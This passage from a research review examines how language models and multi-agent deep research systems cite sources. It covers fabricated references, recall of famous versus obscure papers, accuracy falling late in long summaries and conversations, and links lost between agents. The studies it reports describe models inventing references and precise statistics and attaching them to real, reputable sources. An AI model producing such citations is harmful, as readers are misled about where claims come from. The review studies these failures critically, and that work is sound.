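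The choice of passages may have raised the fabrication rates. Of the 69 references that Topaz and colleagues removed, 50 were published fabrications, so some passages may have had no suitable real paper to cite. The main results don't include a separate rate for the other 19. But a reference could count as correct even if the paper was unrelated to the passage, so fewer than 54.6% of the best model's references may have been usable.

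*Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* describes a 2023 study by Walters and Wilder in which GPT-3.5 fabricated 55% of its references and GPT-4 fabricated 18%. Among the real references, 43% of GPT-3.5's and 24% of GPT-4's had substantive errors. Walters and Wilder asked for references on 42 topics, which let the models choose works they remembered well. Finding a reference for one particular passage is harder, so higher error rates in later tests of that task would not necessarily mean that models have got worse.

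### Why famous papers are easier to recall

Niimi tested whether GPT-4.1 recalls highly cited papers more accurately, using citation counts as a proxy for how often a reference appeared in the training data, which outsiders can't count. Niimi asked the model for five recent papers on each of 20 computer-science topics and checked all 100 references by hand. Fifteen were fully correct, 68 cited real papers but contained errors, and 17 cited papers that did not exist.

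For the real papers, Niimi scored how closely each generated reference matched the true one, with 1 for a perfect match. The best-fitting line was:

similarity = 0.129 + 0.088 × ln(citations)

The line predicts a similarity of 0.53 for a paper with 100 citations and 0.94 for one with 10,000, an increase of about 0.2 for each tenfold increase in citations. The correlation was 0.75, so citation counts accounted for 56% of the variation in similarity.

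Niimi also identifies two thresholds. At about 90 citations, the model starts to shift from piecing a reference together to recalling it, and from 1,248 citations it recalls references almost word for word. The second threshold is misleading because it is the lowest citation count among the near-perfect references, and the model still made mistakes on papers with many more citations. It gave the wrong year, journal and final author for the paper that introduced retrieval-augmented generation, which had 12,218 citations.

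Recalled titles and first authors became more accurate at fairly low citation counts, but co-authors and journals were almost always wrong for papers with fewer than about 1,000 citations. This is probably because people mention a paper's title or first author in many places but list all the authors only in a bibliography.

Niimi found no link between citation count and getting the year right, and concludes that the model guesses the year from when a topic was popular. A simpler possible explanation is that the prompt influenced the year, since it requested recent papers and included a sample entry dated 2023. All four references that Niimi prints as representative errors are dated 2023, although the real papers date from 2020 to 2022. The high accuracy for years in the biomedical study also suggests that models can recall publication years.

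A model can get even famous papers wrong by blending similar ones. One of those four references combined the author list from a well-known 2020 paper, "Generative adversarial networks", with the title "Generative Adversarial Nets: A Review and New Perspectives". The first half of that title belongs to a 2014 paper by the same lead author, and the second half sounds like a survey. This is a merged claim like those described earlier, but the model made it from training data instead of documents in its context.

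New papers are especially hard to recall, since few other texts mention them yet. In *GhostCite*, the share of invalid references rose from 27.61% for those dated 2000 to 98.75% for those dated 2025. Naser (2026), in *How LLMs Cite and Why It Matters*, found that ten models had higher error rates when asked for recent works (74.1%) than for seminal ones (55.0%). Naser's rates count many real papers as errors because the matching rule was strict. Of the references it rejected, 58.3% were close matches to real publications, and 71 of the 75 close matches Naser checked with a web search were genuine.

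### Which parts of a reference fail

Chen, Quan and colleagues (2026) examined the errors field by field in *Where Fake Citations Are Made*. They asked nine open models, with 8 to 32 billion parameters, for lists of 5, 10 or 15 references on 50 computer-science topics. They repeated each request in eight citation styles and collected about 108,000 references. A program compared each field with a bibliographic database, and a second model with web search rechecked the doubtful cases. Experts agreed with 93% of 200 sampled verdicts.

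The table shows the percentage correct for two of the models. A DOI is a permanent identifier for a publication.

| Model and list length | Authors | Title | Year | Venue | DOI | Whole reference |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 5 references | 16.0 | 45.8 | 43.0 | 39.8 | 54.9 | 10.5 |
| Qwen2.5-32B, 15 references | 13.1 | 40.2 | 40.6 | 38.6 | 53.5 | 8.0 |
| Mistral-Small-24B, 5 references | 15.4 | 52.7 | 45.5 | 33.2 | 32.6 | 5.0 |
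| Mistral-Small-24B, 15 references | 8.2 | 34.1 | 33.6 | 25.5 | 20.4 | 1.9 |

Citation style made no measurable difference, but authors were the least accurate field in every model, partly because every name in the list has to be right. If a model has an 80% chance of getting each name right, it will get all five names in a list right only 33% of the time (0.8^5).

Chen and colleagues then looked for the source of these errors inside Qwen2.5-32B by training simple classifiers to detect a wrong field from the model's activations. Given a wrong entry and a correct one, a classifier ranked the wrong one as more suspicious 81–92% of the time in the field it was trained on, but only 46–59% of the time in other fields. Guessing would give 50%. The signs of a wrong author list therefore differ from those of a wrong title, at least in this model. In Mistral-Small-24B, the signs had more in common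 across fields.

To find the neurons (single units of the feed-forward networks) involved, the researchers measured how much each one contributed to its network's output:

contribution = |a| × ‖w‖ / ‖y‖

Here *a* is the neuron's activation, *w* is the set of weights through which the neuron affects the output, and *y* is the whole output. They started with about 1.77 million neurons and selected those whose contribution reliably predicted errors in repeated samples of the data. This left 224 neurons for titles, 78 for authors, 129 for years, 51 for venues and 30 for DOIs.

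Multiplying the title neurons' activations by four cut title accuracy from 76.3% to 4.7%. Switching the title neurons off instead raised title accuracy to 82.8%. Switching off the author neurons raised author accuracy from 17.5% to 23.7%. DOI accuracy barely changed when its neurons were off, while year and venue accuracy fell.

Chen and colleagues conclude that the neurons cause errors, but the evidence is weak. With only about 100 references per condition, the improvement in titles amounts to six or seven references. Switching off the selected neurons gave better results than switching off random ones in four of five fields, a result that narrowly missed statistical significance (p = 0.062). The researchers did not amplify random neurons for comparison, so the collapse in title accuracy may only show that amplifying a few hundred neurons disrupts the model. Amplifying the title neurons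 also reduced author accuracy to zero.

### Do models use up their most reliable memories?

Error rates in the lists were lowest for the first two references, rose sharply at the third, and then levelled off. Chen and colleagues suggest that models use up their most reliable memories early. A rise in errors along a list fits the definition of attribution drift, so it matters whether writing a long list makes recall worse or the later entries name works that are harder to recall.

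A model that names the best-known works first would produce the same pattern. Suppose its first reference has 10,000 citations and its third has 1,000. Niimi's line predicts that similarity will fall from 0.94 to 0.74 between them, even if a paper's place in the list doesn't affect how well the model recalls it.

The lower accuracy of longer lists doesn't answer the question either. Suppose a model gets 60% of titles right in the first two references and 35% in later ones. Its average will be 45% for a list of five and 38% for a list of 15, because the first two references make up a smaller share of the longer list. These figures are invented, but they are close to the real ones for Qwen2.5-32B.

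*GhostCite* offers some evidence that models' recall of sources does not keep getting worse as they write more references. The 13 models it tested wrote lists of 10, 20 or 30 references, and list length had no consistent effect on their error rates. A continuing decline should have made the 30-reference lists worse. The comparison could still miss a jump in errors at the third reference, because even the shortest lists would include it.

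Repeated requests also show that models more often cite works they recall well. In *GhostCite*, valid references recurred across runs much more often than invalid ones, and the most frequent ones were landmark papers in their fields. Naser found that 88.9% of the references a model gave in at least two of three runs matched a real publication, compared with 28.6% of those it gave only once. Neither study reports whether the recurring works came first in the lists.

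The simpler explanation is that models name famous works first, since this requires only the known link between fame and recall. Chen and colleagues don't compare a reference's position with its citation count, so position could still have a separate effect. Researchers could test this directly by giving a model a shuffled list of real titles and asking who wrote each paper. If accuracy for the same paper fell when its title came later, position would matter. If accuracy stayed the same, the rise in errors would come from the choice of works.

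### Training a model to remember its sources

Huang and colleagues tried to correct the problem by training models to link each fact to the document it came from. The simplest method, *passive indexing*, adds a document's title to the end of its text and continues training. The model can then learn to predict the title after reading the text, but a user's question rarely repeats that text.

Their alternative, *active indexing*, also trains the model on questions and answers that link facts to titles:

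1. **From source to fact.** A language model picks out important people, places and ideas in a document. It then writes questions that name both the document and one of these items, with answers from the text.
2. **From fact to source.** A search program groups related passages from two to four documents. A language model writes a question that requires several of them and an answer that gives the source title for each claim.
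3. **Further training.** The model being taught trains on the original documents and this new material, which is about seven times as long. It then practises answering questions with citations.
4. **Restricted citations.** When it answers a user, it can cite only titles that exist in the collection.

The table shows the percentage of citations that were correct. Active and passive indexing both used Qwen2.5-7B.

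| Documents | Passive indexing | Active indexing | GPT-4.1 without this training |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Wikipedia | 24.1 | 30.9 | 23.0 |
| Web pages | 8.9 | 29.3 | 0.0 |
| Scientific papers | 2.4 | 32.6 | 0.0 |
| Fictional documents | 2.4 | 24.4 | Not tested |

GPT-4.1 was at a disadvantage because the researchers couldn't restrict it to existing titles, and a language model had made up some of the web pages' titles.

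A separate test on the fictional documents shows why passive indexing fails. With passive indexing, the model identified a document's title from its full text 27.0% of the time. More repetition raised this to 74.6%, but the model's accuracy in naming the source of its own answers fell from 7.8% to 6.0%. With active indexing, the figures were 95.2% for identifying titles and 54.2% for naming sources. To cite correctly, the model therefore needs practice in getting from a fact to its source as well as memorising titles.

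Even with active indexing, the 7-billion-parameter model got about two-thirds or more of its citations wrong on every task. It could cite only existing titles, so its wrong citations were to real documents. Some had titles that merely sounded relevant. For a question about Boston's efforts to widen internet access, the model cited "Integrative Technologies in Smart City Infrastructure" instead of the document about Boston. It also correctly gave the date of a basketball game in Copenhagen but cited the Wikipedia article "Copenhagen", which doesn't contain the date. The scores slightly overstate the errors, because in 7% of the examples in one check, the model cited a document that supported the answer but wasn't the expected one.

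Huang and colleagues argue that such citations can trace an answer to its training data, but their tests don't establish this. The model learns to match a claim with a title, so it could produce the claim from other documents and then add a title that fits, which would make the citation post-rationalised.

Citing from memory helped most when search worked badly. On the fictional documents, the trained model answered 31.9% of questions correctly without retrieval. A system that relied on retrieved documents answered 62.2% correctly with a good search method, but only 19.8% when most of the documents came from a poor method.

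## Whether attribution gets worse as the text grows

A long report will probably contain a wrong citation even if the model's error rate never changes. If each citation has a 3% chance of being wrong and the errors are independent, a report with 100 citations has a 95% chance of containing at least one error (1 − 0.97^100). This is not drift, because the error rate is still 3%. If errors cluster in a few reports, as Hagar and colleagues found with news documents, fewer reports will contain an error, but those that do will contain more.

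Showing drift requires comparing error rates across many citations. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 3% in the first half of reports to 6% in the second, at the usual 5% significance level, a researcher needs about 750 citations from each half. The claims in both halves also need to be about equally hard to source.

### Errors near the end of long summaries

Yang, Yoon and colleagues (2025), in *Hallucinate at the Last in Long Response Generation*, measured how well each part of a summary matches its source document. They tested Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen2.5 7B, Mistral 7B and GPT-4o mini on Wikipedia articles of 1,000 to 8,000 tokens. The models wrote short summaries of 100–200 words and long ones of up to 30% of the article's length.

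A language model split each summary sentence into single facts. An entailment model then compared each fact with the source text, one piece at a time, and kept the highest score, from 0 to 1. Yang and colleagues call the average of these scores "faithfulness". They divided each summary into five equal parts and measured the fall at the end:

sensitivity = 100 × (average score of the first four fifths − score of the last fifth)

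The table shows some of the results for long summaries.

| Model and article length | First fifth | Second | Third | Fourth | Last fifth | Sensitivity |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Llama, 1,000 tokens | 0.77 | 0.74 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 0.69 | 3.3 |
| Llama, 4,000 | 0.74 | 0.71 | 0.68 | 0.69 | 0.64 | 6.5 |
| Llama, 8,000 | 0.76 | 0.70 | 0.72 | 0.69 | 0.61 | 10.8 |
| Mistral, 1,000 | 0.78 | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
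| Mistral, 4,000 | 0.79 | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.0 |
| Mistral, 8,000 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.81 | 5.5 |

Scores fell toward the end of the summaries for every model except Mistral, which showed a clear fall at only two of the eight article lengths. Llama's scores also fell toward the end when it summarized scientific papers, medical papers and government reports. On the medical papers, its score dropped below 0.5 when it wrote 45 sentences.

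These results support the claim that the end of a summary is worse than the beginning, but they are weaker evidence that summaries keep getting worse as they get longer. The last fifth of Llama's summaries scored 0.63 for articles of 2,000 tokens and between 0.58 and 0.64 for all the longer ones, with no steady decline. The average over the whole summary was about 0.72 for the shortest articles and 0.70 for the longest.

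A comparison with human writers suggests that the fall doesn't come from summarizing itself. Human summaries might also score lower toward the end if writers put the main points first and loosely connected material last, so Yang and colleagues scored human-written summaries of news articles from the CNN/Daily Mail collection. The human scores dipped in the middle and recovered by the end, while Llama's fell below 0.6 in the final part. The comparison covers only one model and one collection.

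Yang and colleagues suspect that as a model writes, it relies more on its own earlier text and less on the document. Llama gave nearly four times as much attention to the final sentence of its summary as to the first or middle one. Mistral, whose scores mostly did not fall, gave the three sentences similar attention. This difference fits the explanation, but it is only a correlation across two models, and nobody altered the attention to see whether the errors changed.

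On articles of 7,000 tokens, splitting the article into chunks, summarizing each chunk and merging the summaries cut Llama's sensitivity from 10.3 to 2.0. This suggests that length matters, but chunking shortens both the text the model reads and the text it writes, so either could explain the drop.

These results measure faithfulness, which here means only that the source text supports a statement. They don't measure citations, since a summary of one document can't assign a claim to the wrong document. The scoring method may also exaggerate the fall, because a closing sentence often draws on many parts of an article and will score poorly if no single part supports it.

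In *From Single to Multi*, Belem, Maekawa and colleagues (2024) asked five models for bullet-point summaries of several documents. Later bullet points were less accurate than earlier ones, although accuracy rose over the first three because the models tended to open with general remarks. GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5 Flash also tended to end with one or two general "takeaways", which the researchers counted as errors if they matched none of the expected points. In a hand check of more than 700 bullet points, most errors were vague, redundant or off-topic statements. Statements that the documents contradicted or didn't support made up at most 9% of each model's errors on news articles.

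### Running out of good material

Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025) report a contrary result in *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality*. They asked GPT-4o to write biographies of 183 people from memory. Longer biographies were less accurate, with 94.5% of the facts correct when the researchers requested 100 words and 90.5% when they requested 500.

The researchers then tested whether the text already written was the cause. The model wrote a section on each person's early life, followed by a 200-word section on their career. Extending the early-life section from 100 to about 400 words barely changed the accuracy of the career section, which went from 92.50% to 92.26%. An early mistake didn't spread either. When they planted a false detail in the opening sentence, later sentences were 91.2% accurate, compared with 90.8% after the original opening.

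The model was less accurate when it had to write more about each topic. In biographies about early life and career, 86.0% of the facts were correct when the model wrote 400 words on a single topic, compared with 88.3% when it wrote 200 words on each. Zhao and colleagues conclude that the model runs out of facts it can reliably recall and adds less certain ones. This could also explain why errors in the reference lists that Chen and colleagues studied jumped at the third entry and then levelled off.

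A 500-word biography from memory is very different from a 5,000-word report with sources, so this experiment doesn't contradict the findings on long summaries. But it shows that accuracy can fall in longer answers even when the preceding text isn't the cause. A research agent might likewise start with its best-documented findings and stretch weaker evidence to fill the remaining pages.

### The audit of 14 models

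The largest reported decline in citation quality is in *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers gave 14 models a web search tool, had them write cited research reports, and checked each sentence-link pair in three ways. A program tested whether the link opened, and an LLM judge decided whether the page was about the same topic as the sentence and whether it supported the sentence's facts.

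For 12 of the 14 models, more than 94% of links worked. All 11 models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google scored above 80% for relevance, but their scores for factual support ranged from 39% for GPT-5 Mini to 77% for Claude Opus 4.5. Readers therefore can't assume that a page on the right topic supports the sentence that cites it.

Onweller and colleagues then varied the maximum number of tool calls, such as web searches, that two of the models could make. The table shows the percentage of pairs that passed the factual check.

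| Maximum tool calls | GPT-5.4 | Claude Opus 4.6 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 2 | 78.6 | 80.0 |
| 10 | 45.9 | 74.4 |
| 30 | 43.0 | 69.2 |
| 50 | 38.0 | 61.2 |
| 70 | 35.5 | 61.7 |
| 100 | 37.2 | 58.7 |
| 150 | 16.7 | 57.9 |

Scores for links and relevance stayed above 92% throughout, but factual support fell by an average of 42 percentage points, 62 for GPT-5.4 and 22 for Claude. Onweller and colleagues describe this average as a fall of about 42%, but relative to their starting scores, the two models fell by 79% and 28%. Most of GPT-5.4's fall came at the two ends of the range, and it lost only about 9 points between 10 and 100 calls.

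### What the tool-call experiment leaves open

Onweller and colleagues attribute the decline to "information overload", meaning that models misattribute facts or mix them up when they have more sources to combine. The experiment can't establish that overload is the cause.

The results by number of tool calls don't include sample sizes. Claude's 80.0% at two calls could be as few as 4 pairs out of 5, and GPT-5.4's 78.6% could be 11 out of 14. Every row in the table fits a sample of 142 pairs or fewer, although the real samples may have been larger. If Claude's starting score comes from five pairs, its 95% confidence interval runs from 28% to 99%, and the later fall could be chance. GPT-5.4's fall is too large to attribute to chance, but it might still come from a handful of reports. In the main comparison, the model produced 2,159 checked links. The published success rates fit 30 queries per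 model rather than the stated 130. That would mean about 72 links per report, so 142 pairs would be about two reports' worth.

A small number of reports is a problem because citations vary from run to run. When Selvam and Ghosh regenerated answers under identical conditions, one in seven decisions about whether to cite a particular document changed.

The rule for matching links to sentences could also make scores decline. When a link comes at the end of a passage, the program applies it to all the preceding uncited sentences. If a paragraph has four sentences and one link, and the linked page supports only the last sentence, the program records one success and three failures, even though the link may be in the right place. If a model writes longer paragraphs after more searching, its score can fall even if its links are just as good.

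The experiment did not fix output length. A model that makes 150 tool calls can write a longer report with more specific claims than one that makes two, so the experiment doesn't separate the effect of more sources from the effects of longer text or harder claims. The limit on tool calls is also only a maximum, so a model with a higher limit may not read proportionally more pages.

Shortened source text is another possible cause. The judge of relevance saw only 5,000 characters of each page, or roughly 800 words. Onweller and colleagues don't say whether the factual check had the same limit, but their outline of the procedure gives both judges the same page content. If the limit applied to both, the factual check would fail any claim whose evidence came later in the page. Deeper searches may lead to longer documents, so these failures could become more common and look like drift. The high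 relevance scores don't rule this out, because a page's topic is usually clear from its opening.

Results from DeepResearch Bench give some reason to suspect that the check was too strict. Onweller and colleagues took some of their queries from that benchmark. In its tests of four dedicated research agents from 2025, sources supported 78–90% of each agent's citations, while the newer models in the audit scored 39–77%. Different agents and claims could explain some of the gap, but so could the matching rule or shortened pages.

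Onweller and colleagues did not search the other retrieved pages for the missing facts, so even a real decline would not necessarily mean that models misassigned claims more often. The models may have confused similar documents, as the binding experiments would predict for long lists, but this is only one possible explanation.

### Other tests of quantity

Other results don't show a simple rise in errors with more sources. When Belem and colleagues increased the number of documents from 2 to 10, the share of unsupported or unwanted bullet points changed by no more than about 5 percentage points for most models, and by up to 10 for Gemini 1.5 Flash. The summaries did leave out more of the relevant information, and the models became more likely to summarize a topic that none of the documents covered, but neither problem is a case of giving a claim the wrong source.

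*Can Search Agents Correct Their Own Errors?* (2026) gave two agents a misleading hint and then 20 results per search instead of five. Their searches found 8.6 percentage points more of the relevant documents, but accuracy changed by only 0.5 points. With 100 questions, the confidence interval for the change in accuracy runs from −5 to 6 points, so the experiment rules out a large decline but not a modest one. It also measured the accuracy of answers rather than of citations.

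A system can cite more sources than another and still invent a smaller share of them. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, OpenAI's research agent gave 41 web addresses per query and invented 3.5% of them, while ordinary models with search gave at most 24 and invented 4.8% on average. But Gemini's research agent gave 113 per query and invented 13.3%.

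*HalluHard* (Fan, Delsad and colleagues, 2026) compares the same models at different reasoning settings. On legal questions, GPT-5.2 cited 647 different references with reasoning switched off, and 46.4% of its claims had a wrong reference or one that didn't support the claim. With reasoning set to high, it cited 920 references and the failure rate was 25.7%. Claude Opus 4.5 cited 734 references at low effort and 1,073 at high effort, and its failure rate barely changed (46.2% and 44.8%). Extra reasoning may have offset some harm from the extra references, but there is no fixed trade-off between the number of references and accuracy.

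The effect of more text may depend on how much evidence a question needs and how scattered it is. *Beyond Context Length* (2026) analyzes four models' answers to 6,550 questions about long texts. Scores fell with length mainly when a question needed a lot of evidence or the evidence was widely scattered. If the same is true of citations, adding 50 irrelevant pages should do little harm to a claim that one page settles, but more harm to a comparison of ten drug trials. The analysis is observational, so it can't show that scattered evidence causes the extra errors.

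### Which documents models cite in a conversation

In *LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* (2025), Laban and Hayashi tested 15 models on tasks that a simulated user revealed bit by bit. One task was to summarize about 20 documents, with citations. At each turn, the user supplied some of the documents and the model wrote an updated summary.

At the first turn, 96% of the citations went to the documents the user had just supplied, and 4% went to documents the user had not supplied. At the second turn, the two batches of documents received similar shares, 48% and 49%. By the eighth turn, the newest documents received 20% of the citations, while those from turns two and three received 8% each. An equal split would have given each batch 12.5%. Documents from the first turn also received a larger share than those from the middle turns.

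The figures are averages, and the effect was usually weaker in stronger models. They also measure only which documents the models cited, not whether the citations were right.

The summaries did get worse when the models received the documents over several turns instead of all in one. GPT-4.1's score fell from 26.5 to 13.3 out of 100, and Gemini 2.5 Pro's fell from 31.2 to 24.9. Unlike the audit, this comparison keeps the documents the same, so the way they arrived must have made a difference. But the score combines coverage of the documents with accuracy of attribution, so some or all of the fall could come from missing information.

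### Citation errors over three turns

*HalluHard* comes closer to measuring drift, because Fan and colleagues checked citations at each turn. They put questions about law, research and medicine to recent models, including GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, and told them to cite a source for each factual claim. Another language model then wrote two follow-up questions. The researchers sampled up to five claims from each answer, and an automatic judge looked for the cited sources online, opening full web pages and PDFs where it could. A claim failed if the reference was wrong or did not support it. The judge agreed with people 97% of the time on references and 88% of the time on whether the source supported the claim.

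The failure rate per checked claim rose over the three turns in all three subjects. In a separate coding test, which looked for invented software packages and functions instead of checking citations, the failure rate fell.

Fan and colleagues argue that models build on their own earlier mistakes. As evidence, they report that some wrong references from the first turn reappeared later. On research questions, GPT-5.2 repeated 34 of 166 and Claude Opus 4.5 repeated 10 of 256. Direct copying is therefore probably a small part of the problem, although an early mistake could also cause different ones later.

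The high error rate may instead come from the follow-up questions themselves. The prompt for the legal follow-ups called for "specific and focused" questions, and models tend to make more mistakes on obscure facts. Fan and colleagues attribute the improvement in coding to the tasks becoming narrower over the conversation, but narrower legal questions could increase errors if few sources answer them. Researchers could test this by asking the same follow-up questions at the start of a new conversation and checking whether the error rate is still high.

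### Does each extra turn make things worse?

A model can become less reliable when a conversation goes beyond one turn without getting steadily worse as turns are added. Laban and Hayashi divided each of 31 instructions into two to eight parts and revealed one part per turn. GPT-4o and GPT-4o mini became much less reliable with just two parts, and dividing the instructions further made little difference.

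Handa and Azad (2026), in *Lost in Conversation or Lost in Translation?*, found a similar pattern in systems that retrieve documents. They tested ten models, including the newer GPT-5.6 Luna and Gemma 4, on questions that require several facts. Spreading a question over several turns lowered answer quality by 11.7% on average. In one set of questions, the loss was 6.2 points for answers that needed two facts, 2.1 for three, and 2.4 for four, even though questions with more facts led to longer conversations. Part of the loss came from retrieval, because the partial questions made poorer search queries. In some systems, repeating the earlier turns nearly removed the loss.

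*The Silent Cost of Conversation History in LLM Reasoning* (Şenol, 2026) reports a much steeper decline. Three older models had to track a changing quantity, such as the stock in a warehouse, over 100 turns. Accuracy fell from about 60% to 10% within 20 turns, although Şenol kept the difficulty of the questions constant. When the models received a correct summary of the current state instead of the conversation, their accuracy was 52 to 59 percentage points higher.

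Şenol's experiment shows that a long history can cause serious errors, but stock tracking is an unusually demanding case. Each answer depends on all the previous changes, so one missed delivery makes later answers wrong. Citing a source doesn't require such a calculation, because the result of a drug trial stays in the same document throughout the conversation. The experiment also doesn't show which part of the history caused the errors, because the summary removed the model's earlier replies, shortened the text and supplied the correct state at the same time.

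### The best-supported claim

Of the three claims, the one about conversations has the best support, at least for citations. Fan and colleagues measured the citation failure rate at each turn for several recent models in three subjects. Controlled experiments also show that spreading a task over several turns can lower answer quality. The evidence doesn't show that citation errors keep rising after the third turn, or that the added errors are claims assigned to the wrong source.

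The evidence for the claim about position is stronger for unsupported statements in general than for wrong citations. The claim about the number of sources has the weakest evidence, even though its figures are the most dramatic. The audit changed too many things at once, and other studies found small or inconsistent effects.

A better test would start with a fixed set of claims, each supported by exactly one document. The model would write a report covering all of them, and the researchers would shuffle their order between runs. If the same claim got a wrong citation more often when it came late, position would be the cause. The researchers could then keep the claims and their order fixed while adding irrelevant documents or unrelated conversation turns. Tang and colleagues do part of this in one version of *L-CiteEval*, keeping the questions the same and padding the documents to 8,000, 16,000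 or 32,000 tokens. Because the correct document for every claim is known, the proposed test could also count misassignments separately from inventions.

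## How citations are lost as text passes between agents

Each agent in a multi-agent deep research system has its own instructions and context window. Most handovers between agents involve rewriting, so the system can lose a citation even if no agent reads or writes a very long text.

### How the work is divided

Open-source research systems tend to have the same roles. A *searcher* fetches web pages and cuts them down to extracts or short summaries. A *researcher* turns this material into a note on one subtopic, with citations. In some systems, a *writer* drafts chapters from the notes. An *orchestrator* assigns the subtopics, then assembles and edits the final report.

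Anthropic's *How we built our multi-agent research system*, a 2025 account of a commercial product, describes a similar division of work. A lead agent starts several subagents, which search in parallel and condense their findings. After the research is finished, a separate agent reads the report and the documents and places the citations.

### One claim, four agents

Suppose such a system researches the invented blood-pressure drug. The table follows the 8-point result from source 1, the trial of 400 adults.

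| Agent | Text it passes on | What happens to the link |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher | "In a trial of 400 adults, the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points on average (source 1)." | It is correct. |
| Researcher | "The larger trial found a fall of 8 points (source 2)." | It is still correct, because the researcher's own source list puts this trial second. |
| Writer | "Trials found falls of 8 to 12 points (source 2)." | The writer merges two results and copies the number 2, which means the smaller trial in the report's source list. |
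| Orchestrator | "The drug lowers blood pressure by 8 to 12 points." | The marker is gone. |

Renumbering citations can introduce errors because each researcher agent may number its sources from 1. In ModelScope's MS-Agent, agents cite one another's notes by codes such as "02e74b", and a later agent has to replace each code with the web addresses listed in the note. Final reports sometimes still contain the codes, which mean nothing to a reader.

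Merging claims can introduce citation errors even when every number is right. *Attributable by Construction* (2026) points out that when a system groups claims that are not quite equivalent, it can cite a source that says something slightly different from the merged claim.

### What four stages do to a link

If each of four agents preserves 90% of the correct links between claims and sources that it receives, about 66% survive (0.9^4). At 99% per agent, about 96% survive. Three agents that preserve 99% and one that preserves 68% would also leave about 66%, so the overall survival rate isn't enough to identify which agent needs fixing.

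The calculation assumes that broken links stay broken, but an agent that can still read the sources may repair some. If each stage also repaired 30% of the broken links it received, the share of correct links would go from *s* to 0.9*s* + 0.3(1 − *s*) at each stage, and 78% would be correct after four stages.

Splitting work between agents also has a benefit, because it keeps each context short. *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax* (2026) compares this benefit with the harm from handovers in a formal model. A single agent has no handovers, but its context grows with every step, which may make its steps fail more often. In the 66% example, splitting the work would preserve more links only if a single agent would have lost more than 34% of them. The experiment on search depth described earlier is too confounded to show whether long contexts cause losses that large.

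### Testing each agent against its own inputs

In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues looked for the agents responsible for failed citations. They studied Nvidia's AI-Q, MS-Agent and TrajectoryKit, the three highest-ranked open-source systems on DeepResearch Bench in May 2026. They compared each agent's sentences only with the text that agent had received, and assumed that this text was correct. The judge, GPT-5 mini, worked through four checks:

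1. It copied out every passage in the agent's inputs that supported the sentence. If the passages did not fully support it, the error was a *hallucination*.
2. It set aside passages that had no citation. If the rest no longer supported the sentence, the error was *uncited input reliance*.
3. It looked for the sentence's own citations. If there were none, the error was *uncited output*.
4. It kept only the passages whose citations all appeared with the sentence. If these did not support the sentence, the error was *insufficient citations*.

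A sentence gets the first label that applies, so an invented claim with no marker counts only as a hallucination.

A swapped citation counts as "insufficient citations". If an orchestrator writes, "In a trial of 400 adults the drug lowered blood pressure by 8 points (source 2)," but the supporting passage cites source 1, the sentence fails the last check. In one real case, AI-Q's orchestrator took figures about central banks' reserves from a note that cited one World Bank document, but cited a different document for them. A sentence that needs two sources and cites only one gets the same label, so readers can't tell from the published counts how many errors were misassignments.

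An orchestrator can also fail the last check by dropping a redundant source. If a note cites both the trial and the news article for the 8-point result, keeping only the trial can count as a failure, even though the trial is the better source.

The first check can uncover post-rationalised citations. One orchestrator sentence about a Japanese study of food safety contained details that were missing from the agent's inputs. The cited web page discussed some of these details, which Hirsch and colleagues take as a sign that the model already contained information about the subject.

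The automatic labels matched human judgement fairly well. Two annotators each labelled the same 50 sentences from AI-Q (Cohen's kappa 0.71), and a third settled their disagreements. The automatic label matched the final human label for 76% of sentences (kappa 0.62), and the automatic and human choices of supporting passages agreed for 75% of the relevant sentences. With 50 sentences, the 95% confidence interval for the 76% is about 63% to 86%, so small differences between error types mean little. The check did not cover the other two systems.

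### Where the errors began

Hirsch and colleagues ran 20 English questions from DeepResearch Bench through each system and sampled up to ten sentences per agent for each question. The table shows the percentage of sampled sentences with an error.

| Agent and output | AI-Q | MS-Agent | TrajectoryKit |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Searcher, extracts copied from one page | 3.8 | 6.4 | Not tested |
| Searcher, summaries | 62.0 | 0.9 | 14.9 |
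| Researcher | 70.8 | 46.6 | 50.0 |
| Writer | No such agent | 61.6 | No such agent |
| Orchestrator | 30.9 | 16.8 | 92.5 |

Agents made more errors when they had to combine documents. AI-Q's searcher summarized all the pages returned for a query, while the other two summarized one page at a time. Output based on a single page had error rates of 0.9–14.9%, compared with 16.8–92.5% for all other output in the table. In AI-Q, extracts from a single document were by far the most reliable material.

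Citation recall in the final reports was 58.7% for AI-Q, 28.5% for MS-Agent and 7.1% for TrajectoryKit. To trace the failures, Hirsch and colleagues first checked whether the orchestrator had passed on its inputs correctly. If it had, they followed the supporting passage back to the agent that wrote it and repeated the same check there.

In AI-Q, 84.7% of the errors in final reports began at the orchestrator and 14.8% at the researcher, even though the researcher's error rate was more than twice as high. One reason is that the orchestrator writes every sentence of the final report, while much of the researcher's text never reaches the report.

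The tracing method also overstates the orchestrator's share of the errors, because it works backwards and stops at the first agent that fails. If a researcher invents a figure and the orchestrator then drops its marker, the method attributes the error to the orchestrator alone. A perfect orchestrator would remove fewer than 84.7% of the errors, because some of the researchers' mistakes would still reach the reader.

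About 70% of the errors traced to AI-Q's orchestrator were citation errors, and the rest were hallucinations. In TrajectoryKit, 95% of the errors in final reports were hallucinations. Its orchestrator often attached invented, precise statistics to real sources.

Errors from earlier agents can reach later ones with citations to reputable sources. In one AI-Q run, the searcher's summary of articles about a new US Space Force office included plans to share tracking data that none of the articles mentioned. The researcher repeated the plans and cited the articles, and the orchestrator accurately summarized the researcher's note. In another run, a researcher made up commands for Google's cloud software and cited the official documentation. The orchestrator kept the citation but reduced the commands to a general remark about scheduling, which is harder to recognize as false.

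### Two attempted fixes

Hirsch and colleagues then tested two changes to AI-Q on 50 questions. The first replaced the researchers' notes with raw extracts from the pages they cited. The second added an instruction to the orchestrator's prompt: "do NOT use information which is not backed by citations." Each result in the table is followed by its standard error.

| Version of AI-Q | Citation recall (%) | Citation precision (%) |
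| --- | --- | --- |
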